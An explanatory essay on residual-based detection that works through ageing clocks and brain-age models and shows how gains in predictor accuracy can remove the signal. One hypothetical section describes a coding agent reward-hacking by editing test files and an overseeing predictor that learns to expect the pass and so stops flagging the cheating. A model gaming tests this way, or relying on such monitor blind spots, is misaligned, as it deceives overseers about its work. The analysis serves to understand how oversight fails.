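# When a More Accurate Reference Model Hides the Deviations Used to Detect AI Misbehaviour

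## How a prediction error becomes a warning sign

Residual-based detection uses a model's prediction errors to find a hidden property that nobody can measure directly, such as an illness or misbehaviour by an AI system. An analyst trains the model to predict an easily measured quantity across a large and mostly ordinary population. Most predictions are close to the measured value. When one is not, the analyst treats the size of the error as evidence about the hidden property. The best-documented example comes from ageing research, where biologists train models to predict people's ages from blood samples and treat an overestimate as a sign that the body is ageing prematurely.

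The method depends on prediction errors, which people who build predictive models work hard to remove. A more accurate model might remove the irrelevant errors and make the informative ones easier to see, or it might remove the informative ones too. There is now a fair amount of evidence about which happens in age prediction, but the arguments about AI oversight rest mostly on analogy, and it is not yet known how far the analogy holds.

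### The design in four steps

1. The analyst picks a proxy target: an easily measured quantity with some connection to the hidden property. Calendar age is one example and a test score is another.
2. The analyst trains a reference predictor, the model whose predictions will serve as the baseline. Its fit is its accuracy on cases outside the training data.
3. For each new case the analyst computes the residual, the difference between the prediction and the observed value. Here the residual is always prediction minus observation, so a positive residual means that the model guessed too high.
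4. The analyst flags the cases with unusually large residuals, in whichever direction matters.

These steps do not guarantee that a large residual is meaningful. A residual combines measurement noise, the effects of gaps in the model and, sometimes, a part that tracks the hidden property. That last part is the deviation signal, and the steps are useful only when the residual contains it.

In *The informative error*, Hertel, Frenzel and colleagues worked out the general logic for medicine and tried it on obesity. Their proxy target was waist circumference, and the hidden trait was the metabolic damage that tends to come with a large waist. They predicted waist size from eight routine health measures, including blood pressure and triglycerides, in about 3,500 people from north-eastern Germany. The model's fit was modest, explaining 43% of the variance among women and 33% among men. They then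 tested whether the residual, adjusted for actual waist size and age, was associated with cardiovascular deaths.

The standard measure for such a check is the hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which an event such as death occurs in two groups, or at two values of a measure one unit apart, with 1 meaning no difference. Each additional point of residual was associated with a hazard ratio of 1.05, so of two people with the same waistline, the one whose blood work suggested a bigger waistline had the higher risk. When Hertel and colleagues applied a cut-off to the residual, it flagged 205 people who were not severely obese by body mass index but died of cardiovascular causes at 2.19 times the rate of their unflagged peers. The predictor's fit was mediocre, but they argue that a predictor built for this purpose should be judged by the information in its errors. They therefore test the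 residual against a separate outcome before trusting it, a step missing from the bare four-step design.

### Guessing age from DNA

Cells attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA, mostly at CpG sites, where the base cytosine sits next to guanine. The pattern of these tags, called DNA methylation, changes over a lifetime. A laboratory chip can read hundreds of thousands of these sites from one blood sample. Bernabeu, McCartney and colleagues had readings at 752,722 sites for each of 18,413 Scottish volunteers (*Refining epigenetic prediction of chronological and biological age*, 2023).

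Chronological age is the time since birth. The consensus definitions in *Biomarkers of aging for the identification and evaluation of longevity interventions* (2023) express biological age as the chronological age at which the average person in a reference population shows the same amount of age-related change. A 60-year-old whose body resembles that of the average 66-year-old would have a biological age of 66. Biological age can't be measured directly, so researchers can't train a model directly on it, whereas date of birth is in every medical record.

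In 2013 two groups published methylation clocks trained on chronological age. Hannum and colleagues used blood from 656 people aged 19 to 101, while Steve Horvath built a clock that covered 51 tissues and cell types. Researchers usually build such clocks with elastic net, a form of regression that gives a weight to each site that helps predict age, regardless of what the site does in the body, and drops most of the others. The predicted age is the weighted sum of the methylation levels at the remaining sites.

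The difference between predicted and actual age is distorted because regression pulls predictions towards the average age of the sample, so young people tend to come out too old and old people too young. To remove this distortion, researchers regress predicted age on chronological age and use the residual, which measures how far a person's predicted age exceeds what is typical for people of the same age. This residual is usually called age acceleration. The name is unfortunate because one blood sample cannot show how fast someone is ageing, and *Biomarkers of aging for the identification and evaluation of longevity interventions* proposes "age deviation" instead.

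Researchers interpret the leftover error as ageing on the reasoning that methylation drifts because bodies age, so a person whose pattern has drifted further than their peers' has aged more. The weak point is the assumption that something that changes with age also measures ageing. In *Clarifying the biological and statistical assumptions of cross-sectional biological age predictors*, Sluiskes, Goeman and colleagues (2024) offer grey hair as a counterexample, because it tracks age but few people would accept it as a measure of biological age. They also point out that the residuals are by definition noise in the regression model that produces a clock, yet researchers then treat them as a measurement.

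Still, there was evidence for this reading. Several studies found that people with positive residuals on the early clocks died sooner than others their age, although the association disappeared with later, much more accurate clocks.

### The perfect-predictor puzzle

If a clock improved until it predicted age without error, it would assign an age of exactly 60 to every 60-year-old, whether a marathon runner or a patient with heart failure. Every residual would be zero, and a quantity that is the same for everyone cannot correlate with health or anything else. Hertel and colleagues remark that there would be no reason to pay for an expensive molecular analysis that gives the same information as asking people their age.

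This puzzle matters in practice because Bernabeu and colleagues expect near-perfect clocks as samples grow, and their own clock for chronological age already had a median error of 2.3 years. But the puzzle settles only the case of a perfect clock. It leaves open whether a clock that is typically off by two years reveals more or less about health than one that is off by five.

The puzzle is also much older than methylation clocks. Moreira's history of the field, *Unsettling standards*, traces one of the first uses of "biological age" to a 1947 paper by the New York endocrinologist Harry Benjamin. Four years later the anatomist Irwin Mackay Murray, with advice from the statistician Ronald Fisher, proposed estimating it by multiple regression on several bodily measurements. In that approach, as described in *Common methods of biological age estimation* (Jia, Zhang and Chen, 2017), biological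 age is the chronological age that the regression predicts. A perfect regression would therefore give everyone a biological age equal to their chronological age.

Two psychologists at the US National Institute on Aging, Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, attacked the whole programme at a conference in 1977. They objected, among other things, that researchers were validating proposed replacements for chronological age by how well they agreed with chronological age. This objection is closely related to the puzzle, though it concerns the choice of standard rather than the vanishing residual. Baker and Sprott (1988), in *Biomarkers of Aging*, define a biomarker of ageing as a better predictor than chronological age of how well someone will function late in life, so a perfect copy of chronological age, which would predict equally well, would not qualify.

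Sluiskes and colleagues call this puzzle the biomarker paradox, citing papers by Ingram (1988) and Hochschild (1989). According to *Biomarkers selection and mathematical modeling in biological age estimation*, Hochschild responded by reversing the regression to predict each marker from age, and was the first to do so. *A new approach to the concept and computation of biological age* (Klemera and Doubal, 2006) refers to the "paradox of biomarkers" as already known.

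Klemera and Doubal kept the reversed regression and added an explicit model. Biological age B equals chronological age C plus a personal deviation Δ, and each marker x follows B with some noise:

B = C + Δ

x = q + kB + ε

Each marker reading x then implies an age, (x − q)/k. The estimate of B is an average of these implied ages that gives more weight to less noisy markers. The preferred version also includes chronological age as a marker. *Progress in biological age research* gives the formulas for both versions.

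The paradox is somewhat weaker under this model. The scatter of a marker around its age trend has variance k²Var(Δ) + Var(ε). For a marker with a real age trend, that sum can be zero only if Δ is zero for everybody, so a marker could track the calendar perfectly only if nobody aged faster or slower than anyone else. This argument assumes that a marker responds to Δ exactly as strongly as it responds to C, and Sluiskes and colleagues prove that data collected at a single point in time cannot test this assumption. Klemera and Doubal also found that chronological age alone is typically a more precise estimate of biological age than the output of the older regression method. Their decision to count chronological age as a marker remains controversial, as *Molecular markers, mechanisms and metrics of biological aging* notes.

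### The same design applied to a coding agent

The same arithmetic applies outside biology, as in this hypothetical example. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software on its own, works on a task that automated tests will grade. A second model reads the transcript of the agent's commands and messages and predicts whether the tests will pass. The test result is the proxy target, with a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0. The hidden property is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring, for instance by rewriting the tests. If the transcript shows muddled, half-finished work, the predictor gives a pass a low probability. If the tests pass anyway, the residual is strongly negative and the overseer flags the run. But if further training teaches the predictor that runs in which the agent edits the test file usually pass,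 it will predict the pass, the residual will shrink to almost nothing, and the overseer will not flag the run, even though the transcript contains evidence of cheating. The parallel with clocks is imperfect because cheating changes the test result, while illness cannot change a date of birth.

### Smaller residuals, lost signals and missing data

Besides the hazard ratio, three statistics recur in this literature. Mean absolute error is the average size of a predictor's errors, ignoring their direction. (Bernabeu and colleagues use the abbreviation MAE for the median instead.) Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the hidden property scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it; 0.5 is guessing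 and 1 is perfect separation. Mean absolute error measures fit to the proxy target. Cohen's d and AUC, like the hazard ratio, can measure how well a residual tracks the hidden property, and a change in fit does not by itself determine how they change.

Residuals can shrink without losing the signal. If every residual in a group falls by half, the mean absolute error also halves, but the ranking of people stays the same. So do Cohen's d, the AUC, and the hazard ratio if it is stated per standard deviation, as is common. A fixed rule such as "flag anyone more than five years over" would catch fewer people, but the analyst could correct this by lowering the threshold.

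Signal loss is a fall in the residual's association with the hidden property, and it can happen without any change in the residual's size. In a simulation, Sluiskes and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial people, each with two markers. The first marker was the sum of chronological age, the personal deviation Δ and some noise. The second replaced Δ with an unrelated random quantity of the same variance. Both markers fit chronological age equally well. With a variance of 3 for Δ (or its replacement) and 2 for the noise, both leave a residual with a variance of 5 after accounting for age. Yet the correlation between the residual and Δ is √(3/5), or about 0.77, for the first marker and zero for the second. A researcher who had only the markers and the dates of birth could not tell which marker contained Δ.

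Blood methylation data contain plenty of information about mortality. Bernabeu and colleagues trained a predictor on time to death, using age, sex and methylation-based scores for smoking and blood proteins, and its age-adjusted output had a hazard ratio of 1.52 per standard deviation in cohorts outside the training data. Training a model on chronological age does not require it to preserve this information, but a different training target can bring it back. The problem is more serious when the data themselves lack the information. If the coding agent's transcript had left out all file edits, and the edits had left no other trace in it, no choice of target would help, and the overseer would have to start recording the edits.

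## Why the same gain in accuracy can sharpen or remove the signal

An ageing clock that is typically off by two years can be more or less informative about health than one that is off by five, depending on where the extra accuracy came from. A predictor with only two inputs is enough to show why.

### A predictor with two inputs

Let C again be a person's chronological age, and write D for the hidden personal deviation, earlier called Δ. Assume for now that D averages zero and is independent of C. The predictor has two inputs, both already converted to years:

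X1 = C + D + e1

X2 = C + e2

The errors e1 and e2 are independent of each other and of everything else. X1 could be a blood marker that rises faster in people who are ageing faster. X2 is a proxy-only feature, which means it helps to predict age but carries no information about D. X2 could be a methylation site that changes at the same pace in healthy and sick people.

If the people in the sample range widely in age, the best linear predictor is very nearly a weighted average of the two inputs. Give X1 the weight w and X2 the weight 1 − w. Chronological age then cancels out of the residual (prediction minus C, as before):

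R = w(D + e1) + (1 − w)e2

Write v1 = var(D) + var(e1) for the scatter of X1 around true age, and v2 = var(e2) for the scatter of X2. The variance of R is w²v1 + (1 − w)²v2, and the weight that makes it smallest is

w = v2/(v1 + v2)

So the noisier an input is as a guide to age, the less weight it gets. D enters this formula only through v1, where it counts in the same way as e1, and the calculation therefore does not distinguish a year of ill health from a year of laboratory noise.

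Putting w back into the variance gives var(R) = v1v2/(v1 + v2). The covariance between R and D is w·var(D), which leads to the squared correlation between the residual and the hidden deviation:

corr(R, D)² = var(D)·v2/(v1(v1 + v2))

### From five years of error to three

Suppose var(D) is 9 and var(e1) is 16, so the deviation has a standard deviation of three years and the noise one of four. With X1 alone the residual is D + e1. Its standard deviation, called the typical error from here on, is √25 = 5 years, and its correlation with D is 3/5 = 0.6. (For bell-shaped errors the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the typical error, so four years here.)

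Now suppose a better laboratory technique removes all the noise from X1. The residual then equals D, so the typical error drops to 3 years and the correlation rises to 1.

We could instead keep the noise in X1 unchanged and add X2 with v2 = 14.06. The best weight on X1 is then 14.06/39.06 = 0.36. The typical error again drops to 3 years, but the correlation falls to 0.36.

Suppose an illness adds five years to D on average without changing the spread of D. The table gives Cohen's d and the AUC for telling sick people from healthy ones by their residuals. It also includes a predictor that averages X1 and X2.

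| Predictor | Typical error (years) | Correlation with D | Cohen's d | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 5.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| X1 with its noise removed | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.88 |
| X1 and X2, best weights | 3.0 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| X1 and X2, equal weights | 3.1 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The equal-weights row shows that the signal can weaken without a new input. A model that moves from near-equal weights to the best ones, as it might with more training data, predicts age slightly more accurately but becomes noticeably worse at identifying sick people.

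When the gain in accuracy comes from removing noise in X1, the correlation with D equals 3 divided by the typical error, so it rises as the error falls. When the gain comes from adding better and better versions of X2, the correlation equals 0.12 times the typical error, so the two fall together. A predictor that reached a one-year error the second way would have a correlation of 0.12 with D. At zero error it would be the perfect clock, which Kriukov, Efimov and colleagues (2025), in *Do we actually need aging clocks?*, consider useful in forensics and irrelevant to health.

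Cleaning up X1 can't bring the typical error below three years, because D contributes three. Any further gain has to come from giving D less weight. In practice nobody knows the spread of D, so an analyst can't tell when a clock's error has fallen below this limit.

We cannot tell from accuracy alone which of the two things has happened. If all the quantities are normally distributed, the noise-free predictor and the two-input predictor produce statistically identical scatterplots of predicted against actual age. One common explanation of the problem is therefore too simple. *Aptamer-Based Platforms for Human Aging Biomarkers*, a review of clocks built on blood proteins, attributes the weaker mortality prediction of very precise clocks to a fitting procedure that penalises individual deviation. But the procedure penalises measurement noise just as much, and a clock that improves by removing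 noise predicts both age and mortality better.

### How proxy-only features get in

Hertel and colleagues call what X2 does conceptual overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises accidents of its training data and does worse on new cases, whereas here the fit on new cases improves. They consider an input safe if it is statistically independent of the proxy target once the hidden trait is known. If the hidden trait is biological age, C + D, then X1 passes because a person's date of birth adds nothing to what C + D already implies about X1. X2 fails because it follows the calendar directly.

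Hertel and colleagues give the example of body mass index as a proxy for metabolic health. The index is biased because muscle raises it without harming metabolism. A researcher who predicts the index from blood chemistry can improve the fit by including substances that indicate muscle mass, such as creatinine, but the resulting measure is as biased as the index. Leaving those substances out may lower the fit while making the residual more informative. Hertel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing inputs on theoretical grounds where possible. They concede that this is often impossible with very large sets of inputs, such as those used to build methylation clocks.

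The usual practice of minimising age error tends to have the opposite effect. In *Brain-age models with lower age prediction accuracy have higher sensitivity*, Schulz, Siegel and Ritter (2025) argue that it shifts weight towards features that track age closely and vary little between people of the same age. Features that vary more lose weight, and those are often the ones that disease affects. In the notation above, v2 is smaller than v1 partly because v2 does not include D. Undiagnosed illness in the training data can make this worse because it adds to v1.

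This conclusion changes if the data contain no proxy-only features. In *Estimation of brain age delta from brain imaging*, Smith, Vidaurre and colleagues (2019) simulated 20,000 people aged roughly 45 to 75, each with a true brain age that differed from their calendar age by a random amount with a standard deviation of two years. They mixed this brain age with 99 unrelated sources of variation to create 3,000 artificial imaging measures, then tried to recover the deviation. In general, smaller residuals went with better recovery. The two-input model predicts this result for such data, because every measure that carried information about age carried it through brain age, deviation included, so none of them played the role of X2. The simulation therefore fairly represents what happens when a model gets better at separating signal from noise, but it could not have revealed the loss that proxy-only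 features cause.

### Recovering the deviation from the raw inputs

Adding X2 removes information from the residual but not from the data. Everyone's chronological age is on record, so an analyst can subtract it from X1. The result, X1 − C, equals D + e1 and correlates 0.6 with D whether or not X2 exists. X2 − C equals e2, which is of no use in this model. Someone who has kept only the predicted age and the date of birth cannot separate X1 from X2 and is limited to a correlation of 0.36, which is a practical reason to store the inputs along with the prediction.

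Sluiskes and colleagues proved that data on age alone cannot identify which input is X1, so the analyst needs a theory of the markers or data on later health.

Regressing the markers on age, instead of age on the markers, does not solve this by itself. The method in *A new approach to the concept and computation of biological age* gives more weight to less noisy markers. In the two-input example, it again gives X1 a weight of 0.36 and X2 a weight of 0.64, and the correlation with D is again 0.36. Adding chronological age as a marker moves every estimate towards chronological age by the same proportion, which changes the size of the residuals but not their ranking. Smith and colleagues also tried a reversed regression, which weights each input's departure from its age trend by how strongly the input covaries with age. X1 and X2 covary equally with age, so they get equal weights and the correlation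 rises to 0.48, still below the 0.6 that X1 gives alone.

Sluiskes and colleagues tested whether unreliable weights are still worth using. They created four artificial data sets, each with 1,000 people and three markers. The observable relation between the markers and age was the same in all four, and only the hidden relation between the markers and the deviation varied. They compared ordinary regression and the Klemera–Doubal method with a crude rule that kept the sign of each marker's coefficient but made all the weights equal. When each marker responded to the deviation exactly as it did to age, both methods beat the crude rule. When the two responses were unrelated, the fitted weights captured little but noise and the crude rule did better. When they were partly related, which the researchers consider the most realistic case, the crude rule beat ordinary regression but did worse than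 Klemera–Doubal. When the markers responded to the deviation in the opposite direction, every method failed. Sluiskes and colleagues concluded that the direction in which a marker changes with age is usually informative about the deviation, but the size of the change may not be.

Sluiskes and colleagues then tried the same comparison on real people, using 59 blood metabolites from 2,267 participants in the Leiden Longevity Study, 309 of whom died during follow-up. A penalised regression on all 59 metabolites predicted age with a root-mean-square error of 6.01 years. An ordinary regression on the 26 metabolites that individually correlated with age was slightly less accurate, at 6.18 years, but its age-adjusted residual was more strongly associated with mortality. Giving the same 26 metabolites equal weights produced about as strong an association as the ordinary regression. When the researchers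 drew the weights at random 1,000 times, keeping only the signs, more than half of the draws produced a stronger association than the penalised regression.

This result is striking but limited. The participants' ages had a standard deviation of 6.7 years, so guessing the average age for everyone would have been almost as accurate as either regression, and neither was close to a perfect clock. The comparison also changed both the set of metabolites and how they were weighted, and Sluiskes and colleagues offer it as an illustration from one modest data set. It does show that the predictor with the lower age error can be the weaker predictor of mortality, even when neither is accurate enough to raise the perfect-predictor puzzle.

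### Shrinkage toward the mean

The derivation assumed a wide age range. With a narrower one, predictions are also pulled towards the average age of the sample. An extreme case from *Mind the gap*, by de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues, shows why. If the inputs are useless, the safest guess for everybody is the middle of the age distribution. Useful inputs weaken this pull but don't eliminate it.

In the two-input model, write V for the variance of age in the sample and u for v1v2/(v1 + v2), the residual variance found earlier. The best predictor multiplies each person's estimated distance from the average age by

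λ = V/(V + u)

and the residual becomes

λR − (1 − λ)(C − average age)

The second term is unrelated to health. It gives the residual a correlation of −√(1 − λ) with age and reduces the typical error to √(λu).

A narrow age range can therefore make a model appear to fit well. De Lange and colleagues trained the same type of model on brain measurements from two data sets: 41,285 people aged 45 to 82 in UK Biobank, and 622 people aged 18 to 87 in a Cambridge study, Cam-CAN. The mean absolute error was 4.2 years in UK Biobank and 7.2 years in Cam-CAN, but the predictions correlated less well with age in UK Biobank (0.72) than in Cam-CAN (0.88). De Lange and colleagues attribute the smaller errors to the narrower age range, in which a prediction near the average age could not be very far off.

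The standard deviations of age in those two samples were 7.5 and 18.4 years. Applying them to X1 alone shows that the size of the error is a poor measure of the signal. The typical error would be 4.8 years in the wider sample and 4.2 in the narrower one, although the marker is identical. The raw residual's correlation with D would be 0.58 in the wider sample and 0.50 in the narrower one, but 0.6 in both once the analyst removes the effect of age. The weights on X1 and X2 also keep the same ratio however narrow the age range is, so the main result does not depend on a wide range.

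Smith and colleagues also attribute shrinkage to penalties that keep regression weights small, a cut-off age distribution and noisy inputs. Treder, Shock and colleagues (2021), in *Correlation Constraints for Regression Models*, prove that in ordinary least squares the residual can never correlate positively with age in the training data. They discuss the same negative correlation for ridge regression, which adds a penalty, and for a non-linear form of ridge regression. In their simulations, heavier penalties made the correlation stronger. The problem also arises outside age prediction. Some psychologists predict a person's cognitive score from brain features and treat the residual as a measure of resilience. *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* describes the same artefact in this residual, for statistically identical reasons, and shows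 that it grows when the inputs predict poorly.

Shrinkage can produce false discoveries. *A Nonlinear Simulation Framework Supports Adjusting for Age When Analyzing BrainAGE* analyses brain-scan data in which the raw brain-age gap (the age predicted from a scan minus chronological age) correlated −0.63 with age. Other variables of interest correlated with age by as much as 0.3. A variable that correlated 0.3 with age, and was related to the gap only through age, would show a correlation of about −0.19 with the gap, which would be highly significant in a large sample.

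Less accurate predictors can falsely appear to detect more. *Brain age has limited utility as a biomarker for capturing fluid cognition* (2024) compared 26 age-prediction models in older adults. The raw gaps between predicted and actual age explained more of the variation in fluid cognition (abilities such as memory and processing speed) when they came from less accurate models. But a poor model's raw gap is largely chronological age with the sign reversed, and cognition declines with age. After correction for age, the gap explained about 4% of the variation at most, and how much it explained no longer depended on the model's accuracy. Any claim that a less accurate predictor is more sensitive therefore needs to be tested after this correction.

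The correction has two versions. The first is the regression on age already used for methylation clocks. The second fits a line of predicted age on actual age, subtracts the line's intercept from each prediction and divides the result by the line's slope. *Regional brain aging signatures predict mortality through neurovascular immune mechanisms* is a recent study that uses the second version. In the two-input model, the first version gives λR and the second gives R. Treder and colleagues show that the two sets of corrected residuals are identical up to scaling, so they perform equally well in any later analysis of health or cognition.

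For the same reason, neither version can recover what a proxy-only feature has displaced. The correction removes the age term and may undo the factor λ, but it does not change w. With the UK Biobank age spread and both inputs in use, it would raise the residual's correlation with D only from 0.33 to 0.36.

A corrected residual is the right thing to analyse, but corrected accuracy figures are close to meaningless. The formula that de Lange and colleagues examine adds the person's true age to the prediction and subtracts the age trend, so the corrected prediction includes the age it is meant to predict. In UK Biobank this raised the correlation with age from 0.72 to 0.90 and cut the root-mean-square error from 5.2 years to 3.6. They also deliberately degraded models by shuffling the ages of up to three-quarters of the participants, and found that corrected figures looked good even for models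 that had performed badly. Similarly, in simulations by Smith and colleagues, the smallest average corrected gap came from a model that had failed completely. It predicted almost the same age for everyone, so removing the age trend from its gaps left almost nothing.

### When the deviation depends on age or the errors are related

The assumption that D is independent of C matters less than it appears to. Suppose D rises on average by one year per decade of age. The age adjustment removes that trend from the residual, and the earlier results still hold for the rest of D, with a small change of scale. The trend would matter only for judging whether old people as a group are in worse health than they should be, and a residual that compares people with their peers can't show that anyway.

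Deaths cause a more awkward kind of dependence. People who age fastest tend to die first, so the oldest participants in a study disproportionately have low values of D. Sluiskes and colleagues cite work by Nelson, Promislow and Masel (2020) showing that this selection can be so strong that picking markers at random would find more true markers of ageing than a cross-sectional analysis.

Shared errors can change the result completely. Suppose that X1 and X2 come from the same laboratory run and contain the same disturbance s, with a variance of 16:

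X1 = C + D + s

X2 = C + s

X1 is now X2 plus D, so it is a strictly worse guide to age than X2, and the best predictor uses only X2. Compared with using X1 alone, the typical error falls from 5 years to 4, and the error's correlation with D falls from 0.6 to zero. The raw inputs still contain D exactly, because X1 − X2 = D.

With a different pattern of shared error, a proxy-only feature can strengthen the signal. Suppose X2 picks up the disturbance twice as strongly, so X2 = C + 2s. The best weights are then 1.28 on X1 and −0.28 on X2, because X2 now serves mainly to measure the noise. The typical error falls only slightly, to 4.8 years, but the correlation with D rises to 0.8. The theorem that proxy-only features weaken the signal therefore applies to independent errors and does not hold in general.

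By contrast, an input that measures only the deviation can improve the prediction of age while removing the signal. Let X3 = D. Although X3 does not correlate with age, subtracting it from X1 leaves C + e1, which has a typical error of 4 years instead of 5. The best predictor makes this subtraction, so its residual contains none of D. The edits to the test file played a similar role in the coding-agent example.

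Methylation data may well contain inputs of this type. Sluiskes and colleagues point to a study by Levine and colleagues, who trained a model on a measure of age that reflected differences in lifespan and health. The sites with the largest weights did not correlate with chronological age. A researcher who first screens for sites that track chronological age would discard them, and one who uses every site in a regression to predict chronological age may end up using them to cancel the signal.

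### Non-linear models

Most modern predictors are not weighted averages and have no equally simple formula. The same reasoning still applies, because any model trained to minimise squared error in predicting age lowers that error by removing whatever makes age uncertain, including D. A flexible model can also lose signal in a way that a linear model cannot.

Suppose the deviation D has a standard deviation of three years among the middle-aged and six among the old. X1 alone would then correlate 0.83 with D in the old group. Combining X1 with X2, with a fixed weight of 0.36 on X1, lowers this correlation to 0.61. A non-linear model can estimate age roughly and adjust the weights accordingly. Because X1 is a poorer guide to age in old people, the model reduces its weight there to 0.21. The typical error in the old group falls from 3.5 years to 3.3, but the correlation with D drops to 0.38,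 so the model loses the most signal in the group where D varies most.

It is uncertain whether large neural networks do this in practice. Schulz and colleagues varied the penalty on the weights of their linear models and found that the features the models relied on shifted between local and whole-brain measures. They suspect that more complex models rely more on fine-grained local patterns that predict age well and respond little to disease, but they did not test this directly.

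## What happened when DNA clocks became more accurate

In *Improved precision of epigenetic clock estimates across tissues* (2019), Zhang, Vallerga and colleagues tested whether real clocks lose their signal as they become more accurate. They trained clocks on larger and larger groups of people and checked each time whether the residuals still predicted death. The residuals of the most accurate clocks no longer did so reliably. Researchers still dispute why, and the loss may be smaller than it first appears.

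### Sixty-five training sets

Zhang and colleagues collected 13,661 methylation samples from 14 cohorts, with ages from 2 to 104. Saliva provided 259 of the samples, and blood provided the rest. They built 65 training sets by drawing between one and 13 cohorts at random, five times for each number. They trained a clock on each set and tested it on the cohorts left out.

They fitted an elastic net model and a best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP) model to every training set. BLUP keeps all 319,607 sites and gives each a small weight. Both kinds of model became more accurate as the training sets grew. An elastic net clock had the smallest root-mean-square error, 2.04 years.

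The researchers also estimated how accurate a methylation clock could become, using a model that measures how much of the variation in age all the methylation sites together explain. The estimate was 100% among 2,586 unrelated Scots and 99% among 1,299 participants in a study of Parkinson's disease. When the researchers shuffled the ages among the participants, the estimate fell to almost zero. A near-perfect clock is therefore possible in principle, given enough training data.

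If every site followed biological age, differences in biological age between people born in the same year would keep the error above some minimum, as in the two-input model. With an estimate so close to 100%, any such minimum would have to be small. Either people of the same age barely differ in the kind of ageing that blood methylation reflects, or some sites follow chronological age or allow a model to cancel the deviation.

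For the mortality test, Zhang and colleagues used two long-running studies of older Scots. The Lothian Birth Cohort of 1921 supplied 436 people with an average age of 79, of whom 386 had died. The cohort of 1936 supplied 906 people averaging about 70, of whom 214 had died. Each clock was trained on between 335 and 12,710 samples, none of them from the cohort it was tested on. A positive residual again means that a person's blood looks older than is typical for their age.

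The residual became less strongly associated with mortality as the training sets grew. The table compares the clocks trained on the largest datasets with the two clocks from 2013. The hazard ratios per standard deviation are approximate conversions of the published figures.

| Clock | Cohort | Standard deviation of predicted age (years) | Hazard ratio per five years (95% interval) | Hazard ratio per standard deviation | Per five years, after adjusting for cell counts |
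|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannum | 1921 | 6.2 | 1.12 (1.02–1.23) | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Horvath | 1921 | 6.9 | 1.09 (1.00–1.20) | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| Elastic net | 1921 | 3.6 | 1.08 (0.91–1.27) | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| BLUP | 1921 | 3.3 | 1.20 (0.99–1.46) | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Hannum | 1936 | 5.7 | 1.18 (1.02–1.37) | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| Horvath | 1936 | 6.4 | 1.19 (1.06–1.32) | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| Elastic net | 1936 | 3.2 | 1.00 (0.79–1.28) | 1.00 | 1.03 |
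| BLUP | 1936 | 2.8 | 1.25 (0.95–1.64) | 1.13 | 1.21 |

Both older clocks had statistically significant associations with mortality in both cohorts. Neither new clock did in either cohort, although the BLUP estimates came close to significance.

### Why the unit matters

Zhang and colleagues state their hazard ratios per five years of residual, which makes clocks of different accuracy hard to compare. If every residual on Horvath's clock shrank by half, the signal would be unchanged, but a five-year residual would be much rarer, and the hazard ratio per five years in the 1936 cohort would rise from 1.19 to 1.42. A more accurate clock that has lost no signal should therefore have a larger hazard ratio per five years, and a clock has lost signal if its residuals shrink while the ratio stays the same.

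Hazard ratios per standard deviation avoid this problem. The people in each cohort were almost the same age, so the standard deviation of predicted age is close to that of the residual and can be used for the conversion. In the 1921 cohort, the elastic net and Horvath clocks have similar hazard ratios per five years (1.08 and 1.09), but the elastic net clock is weaker per standard deviation (1.06 against 1.13). In the 1936 cohort, BLUP has the highest ratio per five years, at 1.25, but its ratio per standard deviation is well below that of Horvath's clock.

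The conversion also makes the loss look less uniform. In the 1921 cohort, BLUP had the same hazard ratio per standard deviation as Horvath's clock, even though its residuals were about half as large. BLUP also had slightly smaller residuals than elastic net in both cohorts and a stronger association with mortality. The intervals are too wide to establish that the fitting method caused the difference, but these results don't suggest that accuracy alone determines the signal.

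The general decline does not depend on the unit, because Zhang and colleagues tracked it with the z-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error), which is the same whether the residual is in years or standard deviations. For each cohort, they also tested all the clocks on the same people and deaths. However, the 65 training sets overlap heavily, so they are not independent experiments. The larger sets also drew on more cohorts, so the number of people was not the only thing that changed.

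### Lost ageing sites or lost blood cells

One explanation is that training on more people makes the clock drop the sites that reflect biological ageing. Zhang and colleagues describe how this could happen when they discuss whether disease in their training data might have biased the clocks, since at least 2,088 of their samples came from people with a known disease. They argue that if a disease alters a site, the site predicts age less well, so training gives it a small weight or none. This eases the concern about bias, but it also makes the residual less useful for finding sick people.

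The rival explanation is that much of the early signal came from the mixture of cells in the blood. Each type of white blood cell has its own methylation pattern, and the proportions of these types change with age and illness and predict mortality. A clock trained on a few hundred people may rely on sites that mainly reflect this mixture. With more training data, the clock finds sites that predict age better and relies less on those that reflect the mixture.

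To test this, Zhang and colleagues found every site whose methylation was associated with a clock's residual, then calculated what share of those sites are known to differ between cell types. The share was 41% of 12,015 sites for Hannum's clock and 32% of 18,847 for Horvath's, both far more than expected by chance. It was only 13% of 159 sites for the best elastic net clock and 16% of 793 for BLUP, neither of which differed significantly from chance.

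They also repeated the mortality analysis, adjusting for laboratory counts of five types of white blood cell. The estimates for the older clocks fell, and only the one for Horvath's clock in the 1936 cohort remained significant at the 5% level (p = 0.032). It was no longer significant after correction for testing four associations. The estimates for the new clocks hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that cell composition confounds the association between the older clocks and mortality, but the adjusted estimates support a weaker conclusion. On the survival model's logarithmic scale, the adjustment removed about 15% to 40% of each older clock's association, so most of it remained. The associations lost statistical significance, but this doesn't show that they disappeared, especially since they were only just significant before the adjustment.

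A larger American study, *Epigenetic age acceleration and mortality risk prediction in US adults* (Mendy and Mersha, 2025), had a similar result. It followed 2,105 people aged 50 or over for a median of 17.5 years, during which 998 died. The residuals of Horvath's and Hannum's clocks still predicted mortality after adjustment for measured white-cell composition, smoking, weight, income and several illnesses, with hazard ratios of 1.11 and 1.14 per five years. The main blood-cell types therefore seem unlikely to account for the whole early signal.

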